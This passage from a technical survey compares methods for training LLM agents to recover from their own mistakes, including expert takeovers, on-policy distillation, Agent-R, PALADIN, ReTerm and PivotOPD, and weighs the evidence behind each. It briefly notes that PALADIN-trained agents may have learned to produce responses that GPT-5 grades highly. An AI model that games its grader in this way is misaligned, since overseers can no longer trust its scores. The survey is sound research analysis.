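This comparison is better controlled than many of the robot studies, because the same expert produced both kinds of data on problems from the same collection. The students trained on corrections did better with less data. With roughly equal amounts of data, the student trained on the mixture fixed 23 more issues than the one trained on 2,000 expert runs alone. But each score comes from a single trained model, so chance may account for some of the difference.

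Without masking, this student was also trained to reproduce its own early steps, including the useless ones, and it scored 31.8%, almost the same as before training. Training it only on its own successful runs made it much worse. For a 7-billion-parameter student, though, masking made no difference.

The researchers also removed repetitive runs, in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger student's runs were repetitive, and all of these had passed the tests, but leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

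The run in which the student searched for 29 turns suggests a possible reason. The student kept rereading the same files, mostly 50 lines at a time. When the expert took over, it read the next two chunks before identifying the fault, which was in a file the student had already read more than once. Training on those first two actions would teach the student to continue the loop. The run is also a poor example of recovery from a false premise, because the student was stuck but had not committed to a wrong explanation and had made no edits to undo.

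If the student's later mistakes are the most valuable ones to learn from, later takeovers should help more. Lauffer and colleagues trained three students on 372 corrections each, mixed with the same number of expert runs. The students scored 31.0% when the expert took over by step 6, 32.4% for steps 7 to 15, and 32.6% for steps 16 to 30. The highest and lowest scores differ by eight issues out of 500, and all three are close to the student's 31.2% before this training, so the experiment can't settle the question.

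GPT-5 sorted the remaining failures by cause. The share of failed patches that edited the wrong file was 2.7% before training and 2.9% for the best model. GPT-5 received only the last 20 turns of each run, so it could easily have missed a false premise that the agent adopted early.

### Mixing the two models step by step

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, keep closer to the original algorithm. At each step of a run, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student acts otherwise. Whichever model acts, the teacher also writes down what it would do in that state. If $s_t$ is the history at step $t$ and $\tilde a_t$ is the teacher's answer, the student $\pi_\theta$ trains to minimize

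$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t \mid s_t).$$

A wrong edit by the student therefore enters the history but never becomes a target.

Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks. The teacher took all the steps in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. In those last three rounds, the student took 40% of the steps, so the chance that it took any given three steps in a row was $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, and the chance for five was 1%. The training data therefore contain many isolated mistakes but few long stretches of work on a false premise, such as the SymPy agent's repeated edits to `radsimp.py`.

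A second version of the method avoids this by letting the student take up to 40 steps before the teacher completes the run. This resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the teacher also labels the student's steps and the final patch doesn't have to pass the tests.

Both versions used Qwen3 students with 4 or 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter teacher specialized in coding. The scores below cover 466 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

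| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher completes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed by step | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student fixed 18 more issues when trained with step mixing than with on-policy distillation. The comparison with behaviour cloning is less even, because cloning used only 684 runs, all of which had passed the tests. But in a separate test on 100 issues, with equal numbers of training samples, step mixing reached 26% while behaviour cloning peaked at 20%.

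The teacher attempted 2,338 training tasks once each and solved 684 of them, about 29%, so many of its labels come from tasks it probably couldn't solve itself. In the SymPy run, such a teacher might well recommend another edit to `radsimp.py`. The method would keep that advice as long as the run ended in a valid patch.

Li, Qiang and colleagues also had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks by itself and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's. Under behaviour cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both mixing methods, the gap stayed near 0.10. This pattern is consistent with behaviour cloning suffering from covariate shift.

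Claude Opus 4.7 assigned a main cause to each failure. The reported percentages imply that the 4B student edited the wrong file in about 83 failed patches after behaviour cloning, 67 after on-policy distillation, 65 after step mixing, and 53 after training on runs that the teacher had completed. Letting the teacher finish led to the fewest failures of the type closest to the SymPy example, although the student fixed fewer issues overall than it did after step mixing. The counts don't show whether the student learned to leave the wrong file or to choose the right one from the start.

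The paper also concludes that the step-mixed student's remaining weakness is largely running out of context, but it bases this on only the ten or so runs that ended without a patch.

### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation grew out of DAgger but uses the teacher's probabilities in place of its actions. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020), the teacher supervised text that came partly from the student. The method treated each small batch as a new round instead of adding it to a growing dataset.

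Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, stated the method more generally. The student writes a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The teacher then reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training minimizes the average gap between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)\right].$$

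Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the average $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ is over prompts and the student's own answers to them. At position $t$, $P_t$ is the teacher's probability distribution for the next token and $Q_t$ is the student's, which depends on its parameters $\theta$. Both distributions are conditioned on the prompt and the student's answer so far. This form of the divergence is called forward KL. Many later versions swap the two models and use reverse KL, which gives more weight to tokens the student already considers likely.

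Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on summarization, translation and arithmetic, with students of up to 800 million parameters. It improved the students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did. However, the researchers assumed that the student could already write adequate answers.

The method is now common. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 all used it. It gives feedback on every token instead of one reward for a whole run. The teacher only has to read the student's text, which takes less compute than writing its own, but developers need access to the teacher's probabilities.

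### When the text is already wrong

Jiang and colleagues use the term "prefix failure" for a student's text that can't lead to the right answer without backtracking. They argue that the teacher then splits its probability between continuing the text and correcting it.

Suppose the SymPy agent is explaining why `radsimp.py` needs another special case. At the next token, the teacher gives a 50% chance to "Wait" and a 50% chance to continuing the explanation, while the student gives "Wait" only 1%. For a choice between these two options, let $p$ be the student's probability of "Wait" and $q$ the teacher's. The training signal on the student's score for "Wait" has size

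$$q - p = 0.49$$

under forward KL, and

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right] \approx 0.045$$

under reverse KL, about eleven times weaker. If the student gives "Wait" only a 0.1% chance, the signal is about 72 times weaker. With reverse KL, a correction that the student hardly ever makes is therefore also one that it learns slowly. Forward KL pushes harder, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable.

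Even a strong signal doesn't show the student what to do after "Wait". The teacher scores the text as the student wrote it, and that text continues with the explanation about `radsimp.py`. The teacher may favor "Wait" again at each of the next positions, but the text never includes the question of where the empty tuple came from. Learning to write "Wait" may still be enough for errors the student can easily fix, as it was for many of the planted errors in Tsui's tests, but the SymPy agent would also have to open another file and revert its edits.

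The teacher may also give worse advice when it starts from the student's text. *O²PD* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with a teacher that solved 85.8% by itself and a student that solved 73.8%. The more of the student's solution the teacher continued from, the less often it reached the right answer. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a teacher averaged 57.8% from the start of a problem and 53.7% when continuing a student's work. This modest loss is an average over good and bad student work. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) looked separately at attempts that ended in a wrong answer and found that the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's text got longer. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a longer piece of a failed attempt is more likely to contain the mistake.

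### Does training on failures backfire?

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted on-policy distillation to problems that were hard for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. None of the variants they tried improved the student's accuracy, and most reduced it, even though the gap between student and teacher kept shrinking. In a different setting, the same training software raised a weaker student's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation can reinforce errors when the student's text is mostly wrong.

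This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The main test had only 30 problems. Three training runs with the same settings changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 percentage points, and the untrained student's score varied from 40.0% to 46.7% when retested. The paper reports declines in all eight configurations, with a p-value of 0.0078, but that calculation assumes the configurations are independent. If several of them share a baseline score that was high by chance, they will all seem to have declined. The successful comparison also used a different student and easier problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wrong text.

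Drift is a greater concern for agents because a wrong action changes what the agent sees next. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured the teacher's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher assigns lower probability to the student's words. Perplexity rose from one step to the next within a run and had fallen only slightly after 200 rounds of training. They take this as a sign that the teacher's advice becomes unreliable. But a teacher that recognizes a bad action should also assign it low probability, so the rise doesn't prove that the advice is worse.

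Their method, Guided-OPD, has the teacher take every step at first and reduces its share to zero over the first 80% of training. Across three sets of agent tasks, this raised the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter student to 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Keeping the teacher's share fixed did not help:

| Teacher's share of steps | Average partial-credit score | Tasks completed |
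|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 25% | 34.4 | 16.1% |
| Fixed at 50% | 35.2 | 15.6% |
| Fixed at 75% | 35.9 | 14.8% |
| Reduced from 100% to zero | 37.9 | 19.9% |

When the teacher's fixed share was larger, the student made more partial progress but completed fewer tasks. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that it had too little practice at recovering without the teacher. If they are right, Li, Qiang and colleagues might have done better by reducing their teacher's share below 60%, which they don't report trying. But the result may not carry over to their student, because it learned from the teacher's written actions instead of its probabilities.

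### Avoiding the mistaken states or acting in them

Some proposed remedies reduce the student's exposure to its own mistakes. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole attempt if the answer is right but only on an early part if it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's attempt and train the student on the result, which raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average on five mathematics tests by 2.1 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. But the student no longer sees its own wrong steps as context, so it may be learning to avoid mistakes without learning to recover from them. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes other methods that cut off every attempt at a fixed length.

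Other researchers try to improve the teacher's advice. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* first trains the teacher to continue from the student's text. This teacher did so better than one trained on complete problems, especially late in an attempt, but it solved fewer problems by itself. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) strengthens the teacher's signal at a step only if the teacher's action would have improved the student's final result. *UOPD* (2026) has the teacher assess its uncertainty about each action the student proposes, and *SAGE-OPD* (2026) adjusts how much the teacher influences training at each step.

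*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to having the teacher act. In its method, OLIVE, the student takes the first five or ten steps, the teacher takes up to five more, and the student trains only on the teacher's steps. Unlike on-policy expert corrections, OLIVE keeps collecting new starting states as the student improves, and the teacher doesn't have to finish the task. In the results below, the student has 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher has 32 billion. The ScienceWorld tasks are school science experiments in text, and the BabyAI tasks are instructions to carry out in a simple grid world.

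| Tasks completed | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.4% | 0.1% | 38.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 22.3% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Guided-OPD | 27.1% | 0.8% | 67.8% |
| OLIVE | 40.0% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Teacher | 52.1% | 15.6% | 83.3% |

On ScienceWorld, the student almost never succeeded, and it learned nothing useful from having its failed attempts scored, but seeing the teacher act did help. The comparison doesn't include behaviour cloning, so teacher demonstrations from the start of the task might have helped just as much.

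Wang and colleagues did include behaviour cloning in a second ScienceWorld experiment, with GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher. Cloning was ahead for the first two passes through the training tasks and then stopped improving. OLIVE kept improving and finished 13% ahead after five passes. Part of OLIVE's advantage may come from more varied training data, because it collected new teacher actions on every pass while cloning reused one run per task.

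### Finishing more tasks without recovering more often

Neither Lauffer and colleagues nor Li, Qiang and colleagues measured how often their trained students recovered from a given error, so the higher success rates could come entirely from better first choices.

Suppose an agent opens the right file first in 30% of tasks and always succeeds from there. If it recovers in 8.6% of the others, it completes 36% of tasks. To reach 40%, it could either raise its recovery rate to 14.3% or keep the same recovery rate and open the right file first in 34.4% of tasks. Both training methods could plausibly produce either change, since they include expert runs or steps from early in the task as well as corrections. Starting the old and new students from the same saved mistakes would show whether the recovery rate had changed.

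The students in these experiments were also much weaker than the models now in use, and each had a stronger model to learn from, which the strongest models don't have. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using people, more computation or hints to produce the corrections. Jiang and colleagues tested a kind of hint by letting a model see the reference solution while acting as its own teacher. On one mathematics exam, ordinary self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59.7% to 65.4%. Adding their rewriting step raised it to 69.2%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning.

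The SymPy agent could likewise serve as the expert for its own failed runs if it were shown the correct patch. But if the expert takes over at a random step, it might do so before the first failed test, and without that evidence in the record the student couldn't learn when to give up its premise.

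## Do demonstrations built around a located mistake teach recovery?

When an expert takes over at a random step, the student may not have gone wrong yet, so the demonstration may contain nothing to recover from. Several methods therefore find the mistake first and build the training example around it. The method tested with the best controls greatly improved recovery in a simulated household. Gains on real command-line tasks have been smaller, and it is less clear that they come from better recovery.

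### Joining a wrong path to a right one

In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produce its own examples of recovery. The model's tasks were shopping on a simulated website and two text-based activities, doing school science experiments and crafting Minecraft items.

1. The model explores each task as a tree, trying several actions from the same point. The environment scores each finished branch.
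2. Software pairs a failed branch with a good one that split off from the same point.
3. The model rereads the failed branch and judges each action good, bad or uncertain. Software cuts the branch after the first action judged bad.
4. Software adds one of ten stock admissions, such as "I see an error in my actions", followed by the good branch from the point where the two split.
5. The model trains on the admission and the good branch, with the bad actions only as context. The whole procedure then repeats with the improved model.

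The main control, direct revision, adds the good branch at the end of the failed one, so it differs from the located-mistake demonstrations only in where the correction comes. Another control, ETO, trains the model to prefer good runs to bad ones. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on new tasks and on the untrained Llama model's failed runs, each cut at a random step.

| Model | Average score from a clean start | Average score from a failed run |
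|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama, ETO | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama, direct revision | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama, Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

Agent-R leads ETO by less than 6 points from a clean start but by almost 34 from a failed run, so a developer who looked only at the clean-start results would miss most of the difference. On the crafting tasks, the ETO model succeeded 75% of the time from the start and never from a failed run. The failed runs were cut at random points, some probably before any serious mistake, so the ETO model may have been copying the failing pattern or struggling with the format of another model's run.

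Cutting the run early seems to help, although its advantage over direct revision from a clean start shrank from about 8 points to 3 when each environment had its own model. The trained model also identified the first bad action earlier in a run. Yuan and colleagues take this as better error detection, but the model may have become more inclined to call actions mistakes. In one of their examples, the agent opens the kitchen door, says it took the wrong steps, waits a turn, and then walks into the kitchen as planned.

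The joined runs also leave out part of the recovery. If someone applied the method to the SymPy task, the failed branch would edit `radsimp.py` and the good branch would fix `sqrtdenest.py`. The joined run would contain the bad edit, an admission of the mistake and the right fix, but no step that reverts the bad edit. Its test results would come from a copy of the project that never contained the bad edit. This matters less in a web shop, where a new search replaces the old one.

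### Planting the failure

Developers don't have to search for an error that they inserted themselves. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, took recorded runs of agents calling online tools and inserted failures such as timeouts and rejected passwords. They cut each run at the failure and had GPT-5 write a repair, which gave them more than 50,000 annotated runs. The training objective adds a second loss for the text that follows a "Recovery:" tag:

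$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on successful runs, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight the recovery text receives. When the trained agent encounters an error during use, software also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies its remedy. The table shows the share of failures each agent recovered from. The control was trained only on successful runs.

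| Model | Control | PALADIN without the lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

About half of Gemma's improvement depends on the lookup, and without it Llama did no better than the control. Another baseline, in which a critic model chose from a list of ready-made remedies, reached 76.3% with Gemma, more than PALADIN's training achieved without the lookup.

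In PALADIN, GPT-5 wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agents may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5 grades highly. The recommended response to a rejected password is to stop and report the problem, so some of these recoveries may leave the task unfinished. The failures also come with messages describing what went wrong. This training is useful for teaching an agent to respond sensibly to a broken tool, but it doesn't require the agent to abandon a false premise of its own.

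### Masking the harmful steps of failed runs

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, use the failed runs that developers normally throw away. These make up 61% of SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 coding runs. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each run, imagines the shortest correct solution, and labels each step good, unnecessary or harmful. If $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before it, the student minimizes

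$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{<t}),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. This is loss masking with a critic choosing what to mask.

A JetBrains Research blog post about *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* gives an example of a repair the method can preserve. An agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, got one line wrong, and corrected it two steps later. Cutting the run at its first mistake would lose the correction, and deleting only the mistake would remove the error that the correction fixes.

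The student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The scores below are averages over seven evaluations on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| The same, plus 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in all the runs | 29.4% |

With masking, adding the failed runs to the training data raised the score slightly instead of lowering it. The gain over training on successful runs alone was 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.3. This is a modest effect, since retraining the same model with a different random seed moves its score by 1.1 points on average. Masking the successful runs as well removed the gain, perhaps because the critic masked useful steps. When Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps by hand,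 they found that the critic had caught only 28% of the harmful steps and that 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful.

With a critic this unreliable, the student can learn to persist in a mistake. If a run contains three useless edits to `radsimp.py` and the critic has an independent 28% chance of catching each one, it catches all three in only about 2% of such runs. In the rest, the student trains on at least one useless edit, often with earlier ones in its context. If the run never leaves the wrong file, it also contains no recovery to learn from. Slinko and colleagues measured how many issues were fixed but didn't measure recovery, so their result doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

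*ATLaS* (2025) instead takes successful expert runs and trains only on the steps it classifies as critical. Self-correction is one of its four types of critical step.

### Restoring what a failed attempt left behind

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) locates a failed state without marking the step that caused it. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts command-line tasks inside a virtual machine, and software saves the machine's full state before the hidden tests run. If the attempt fails, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from that state with the student's history.

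The teacher knows that the attempt failed but not which test it failed. It also receives a written procedure for inspecting what the attempt left behind, rereading the task, testing the old approach independently, and deciding what to keep, repair or discard. The procedure covers tracing, withdrawing and repairing, but the teacher doesn't have to notice the failure because it has been told. Xie and colleagues keep only continuations that pass the tests and some quality checks, then remove the procedure so that the student doesn't depend on it. The student still sees a short message saying that its previous attempt failed, and it trains only on the teacher's words.

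In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, software saves the machine's state when the student fails a task, and the student later makes 16 attempts from that state. GRPO treats these attempts as one group. Each update combines eight groups from clean starts with two from failures, so the student regularly practices recovery.

| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
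| Fine-tuning on the teacher's recoveries | 25.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.0% |
| ReTerm's GRPO, with restored failures | 34.8% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by 6.8 points, or about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The gain from fine-tuning has no such control, because no model was trained on an equal number of ordinary teacher demonstrations. Some of the overall improvement is probably general rather than specific to recovery, since ReTerm's score also rose from 73.3% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam with no files to repair.

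Xie and colleagues also estimated how often each agent recovered from its errors. A language model sorted the errors in each agent's runs into five types and judged whether the agent had fixed them, and people checked its judgements. The agent trained with restored failures recovered from every type of error more often than the ordinary GRPO agent did, but its recovery rate was at most 32% for every type except misuse of terminal commands. Each agent was judged on its own errors, though, so one may have had easier errors to fix.

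In one example, both agents continued from the same state. An earlier command had left a virtual machine occupying network port 2222, so every new launch failed with a message about that port. The ordinary GRPO agent kept changing processor and network options. The ReTerm agent looked up which process held the port, found the old virtual machine, stopped it, and launched a new one. The message showed that the port was the problem, but not that the agent's own earlier command had caused it. This is one of five cases the researchers selected, so it shows that the trained agent can recover this way, but not how often it does.

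### An exact definition of the decisive mistake

He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, define a mistake by how much work it adds. Let $L(s)$ be the smallest number of actions that can complete the task from state $s$, or infinity if the task has become impossible. The action that leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is a pivotal mistake if

$$L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t).$$

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, needs five more actions to heat an egg. If it takes the egg, it needs four more. If it looks around instead, it still needs five, so it has wasted a turn but not made a pivotal mistake. If it picks up a tomato, it has made a pivotal mistake, because it now needs six actions, starting with putting the tomato down.

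Software with access to the location of everything in ALFWorld can calculate $L$ exactly. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of those runs contained a pivotal mistake. Across Qwen3-8B and two larger Qwen3 models, 59% of failed runs contained one. The first pivotal mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents then spent 18 to 21 more turns without recovering.

He and colleagues replayed Qwen3-8B's 72 failures several times each, changing one thing at a time.

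| Change to the replay | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The model chooses again at the mistaken turn | 6.9% |
| Software supplies the best action at a random later turn | 17.2% |
| Software supplies the best action in place of the mistake | 59.0% |
| The mistake stands, and software supplies the next two actions | 58.3% |

Choosing again didn't help because the model nearly always made the same choice. The median probability it assigned to the mistaken action was 0.999. A rollback would therefore help little here unless the agent also received new information.

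The last two rows show that, with good guidance, most of these mistakes could be undone in a few actions. Guiding the agent for two actions after it picks up the tomato helps about as much as preventing it from picking up the tomato. But the guide has access to the contents of closed cupboards, so those two actions may also lead the agent to an object it would never have found. The replays therefore show that recovery was possible, but not whether an agent can recover without the guide, which would need a separate test.

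### Why the right action stayed rare

He and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary on-policy distillation, using a copy of the model that was given extra advice as the teacher. Failures fell from 79% of tasks to 56%, but almost all the improvement came from runs without a pivotal mistake. Failures that followed such a mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

Training reduced the median probability of the original mistakes from 0.999 to below one in 100,000. But an agent discouraged from taking the tomato won't necessarily take the egg, since it can also walk to the fridge or open a drawer. The probability of the best action rose by ten orders of magnitude but stayed below 1% at all 72 mistaken turns. For example, a rise that large would bring an action from one in ten trillion to one in a thousand.

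After this training, the agent again failed about seven in ten of the 72 tasks, and in about half of the 72 it repeated the same kind of mistake. The teacher was a copy of the student that had been given advice. A stronger teacher might have raised the probability of the right actions further, but the text it scored would still rarely have contained them.

### Separate losses for prevention and recovery

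Most environments have no software that calculates $L$, so their method, PivotOPD, has a larger model read each run together with its outcome. The larger model identifies up to five turns where the student may have gone wrong and suggests a better action for each. PivotOPD treats a turn as pivotal if the student's action differed from the suggested one. In failed ALFWorld runs, at least one of these turns fell within one turn of the true first mistake 77.8% of the time, compared with about 31% for turns chosen at random.

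The larger model also names a recovery action for one or more turns after each mistake, but it doesn't write any reasoning. A frozen copy of the student receives the action as a hint and writes the reasoning that leads to it, so the training text stays close to the student's own style.

Let $c$ be the history just before the mistake, $a^*$ the better action, and $h(a^*)$ the hint. Let $\tilde c$ be the history just after the mistake and $\tilde a^*$ the recovery action. In the kitchen, $a^*$ is taking the egg and $\tilde a^*$ is putting down the tomato. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\bar\pi$ for its frozen copy, the two losses are

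$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prev}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid c,h(a^*))\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid \tilde c,h(\tilde a^*))\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde c)\big).$$

A KL divergence is an average over text from whichever model comes first. The preventive loss is a reverse KL, with the student first, so training can use the response in which the student took the tomato and make that response less likely. The recovery loss is a forward KL, with the hinted copy first, so the copy has to write a new response in which it puts the tomato down. The student then trains on that response without seeing the hint. PivotOPD adds both losses to ordinary reinforcement learning on complete runs.

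A proposition in the paper explains why recovery needs the forward direction. Treat the next action as a single choice, and let $p$ be the student's probability of the recovery action and $q$ the hinted copy's. If the student learns from its own samples, the expected push on the recovery action's score is

$$g = p\,(w - \bar w),$$

where $w$ is the training signal for that action and $\bar w$ is the average signal over the student's choices. The factor $p$ is the reason that reverse KL gave such a weak push towards the rare word "Wait" in the earlier SymPy example, and it weakens learning from rewards in the same way.

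Recovery training draws its samples from the hinted copy and caps the signal at a limit $\delta$. If the hint makes the recovery action at least $e^{\delta}$ times as likely, then

$$g \ge \delta\,(q-p) > 0.$$

Suppose there are only two possible actions, the hinted copy chooses recovery 80% of the time, and $\delta = 5$, as in the experiments. If the student chooses recovery with probability 0.001, the reverse-KL push is about 0.008 and the other push is at least 4.0. If that probability drops to 0.0001, the reverse-KL push falls to about 0.001 and the other stays at about 4.0. Developers choose how to weight each loss, so the sizes matter less than the fact that the reverse-KL push fades as recovery becomes rarer and the other doesn't.

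The proposition also gives a minimum for the recovery loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} \ge q\log\frac{1}{p} - \log 2.$$

In the first example this minimum is about 4.8, and the loss can't fall below it unless the student becomes more likely to recover or the hint becomes less persuasive. The named action may still be wrong, and the student learns bad advice from the larger model just as effectively as good advice.

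One recovery action may not be enough. Suppose an agent still needs three particular actions and has at most a 10% chance of choosing each. With guidance for only the first, it has at most a 1% chance of completing the rest. With guidance for the first two, it has at most a 10% chance. Two recovery turns worked best in ALFWorld, while one worked best in both a simulated shop and a question-answering task. In ALFWorld, PivotOPD's additions increased training time by 12% with one recovery turn and by 94% with two, because software has to replay the run to reach the second turn.

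### Testing recovery from the same 72 mistakes

He and colleagues then had each trained version continue from each of Qwen3-8B's 72 mistakes eight times, without guidance. They counted a version as having recovered if it completed the task in the remaining turns.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Recovery rate | Mistakes with a higher rate than before training | Mistakes with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
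| Before training | 8.3% | | |
| Ordinary distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
| PivotOPD, prevention only | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| PivotOPD | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

After picking up the tomato, the untrained model put it in the microwave and never found the egg. The PivotOPD model set the tomato aside, took the egg and finished the task. Without a guide that could see into cupboards, it recovered about nine times as often overall as the untrained model.

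More than half of this improvement appeared without the recovery loss. The prevention-only model had become better at household tasks in general, which by itself helped it recover. The recovery loss added the other 26.9 points. Both models started from identical states, and the software that located the mistakes was not used in training, so this comparison is strong evidence that the recovery examples taught recovery.

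Overall task success can hide such a difference, because an agent that seldom makes a pivotal mistake has few chances to show that it can recover. With a smaller 1.7-billion-parameter student, the full method completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks and the prevention-only version completed 72.5%. Other changes had larger effects on this student. Giving the hints at random turns lowered success to 62.6%, so location mattered, and using reverse KL for the recovery loss lowered it to 64.5%, as the proposition would suggest.

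The household agents saw at most their last five turns. A coding agent usually keeps its whole record, including its mistakes, so it may find recovery harder. The limited history could also have hurt the household agents, for example by making them forget which cupboards they had searched.

PivotOPD also raised the share of issues that a Nemotron model fixed on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation. This gain is evidence for preventing mistakes rather than recovering from them, because the experiment used no recovery training. The teacher examined only the final action of a failed attempt, so there was no later turn in which to recover.

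### What the teacher knows

| Method | Source of the mistakes | What the teacher or critic receives | Direct measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-R | The student's own runs | The failed run up to each action, with the student as its own judge | Yes, from failed runs cut at random |
| PALADIN | Planted tool failures | The error and the run up to it | Yes, on planted failures |
| Step rejection fine-tuning | A stronger model's runs | The whole run, but not its outcome | No |
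| ReTerm | The student's own runs | News of the failure and a recovery procedure | Yes, but on different errors for each agent |
| PivotOPD | The student's own runs | The run and its outcome to find the mistake, then only the student's view to name the recovery | Yes, from the same located mistakes |

Natural mistakes are harder to locate than planted ones, but they are the ones the student will need to recover from. Hints make them easier to locate but can also make the lesson harder to use. Suppose an agent searches the wrong cupboard and finds the egg in the fridge ten turns later. A teacher that has read the whole run may mark the cupboard search as the mistake and name the fridge as the better choice. The student can learn from this that eggs are often in fridges, but nothing it had seen by that turn showed where this egg was, so it may learn to act as if it already knew, as in the two-file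 example.

PivotOPD's recovery actions largely avoid this problem because the teacher specifies them using the same information the student has. ReTerm's teacher benefits from the information that the attempt failed, but the student also gets this information during training. In ordinary use, the student would have to detect the failure on its own.

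## Does recovery training reach false premises that produce no error message?

Most recovery training covers errors that the agent is told about. PALADIN's planted failures come with error messages, and ReTerm tells the student that its last attempt failed. An agent acting on a false premise may instead see normal-looking results until the run ends, and few researchers have tested whether recovery training helps in that case.

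In their study of failed multi-agent runs, Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it acted on neither.

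### Evidence that separates a premise from its rivals

More waiting couldn't settle the matter, because the agent would see the same silence whether Alex was busy or had never received the question. Checking who had received the message would have settled it. In general, an observation $o$ changes the odds on a premise by the ratio

$$\frac{P(o \mid \text{premise})}{P(o \mid \text{rival})},$$

so it helps only if the premise and its rival predict different things.

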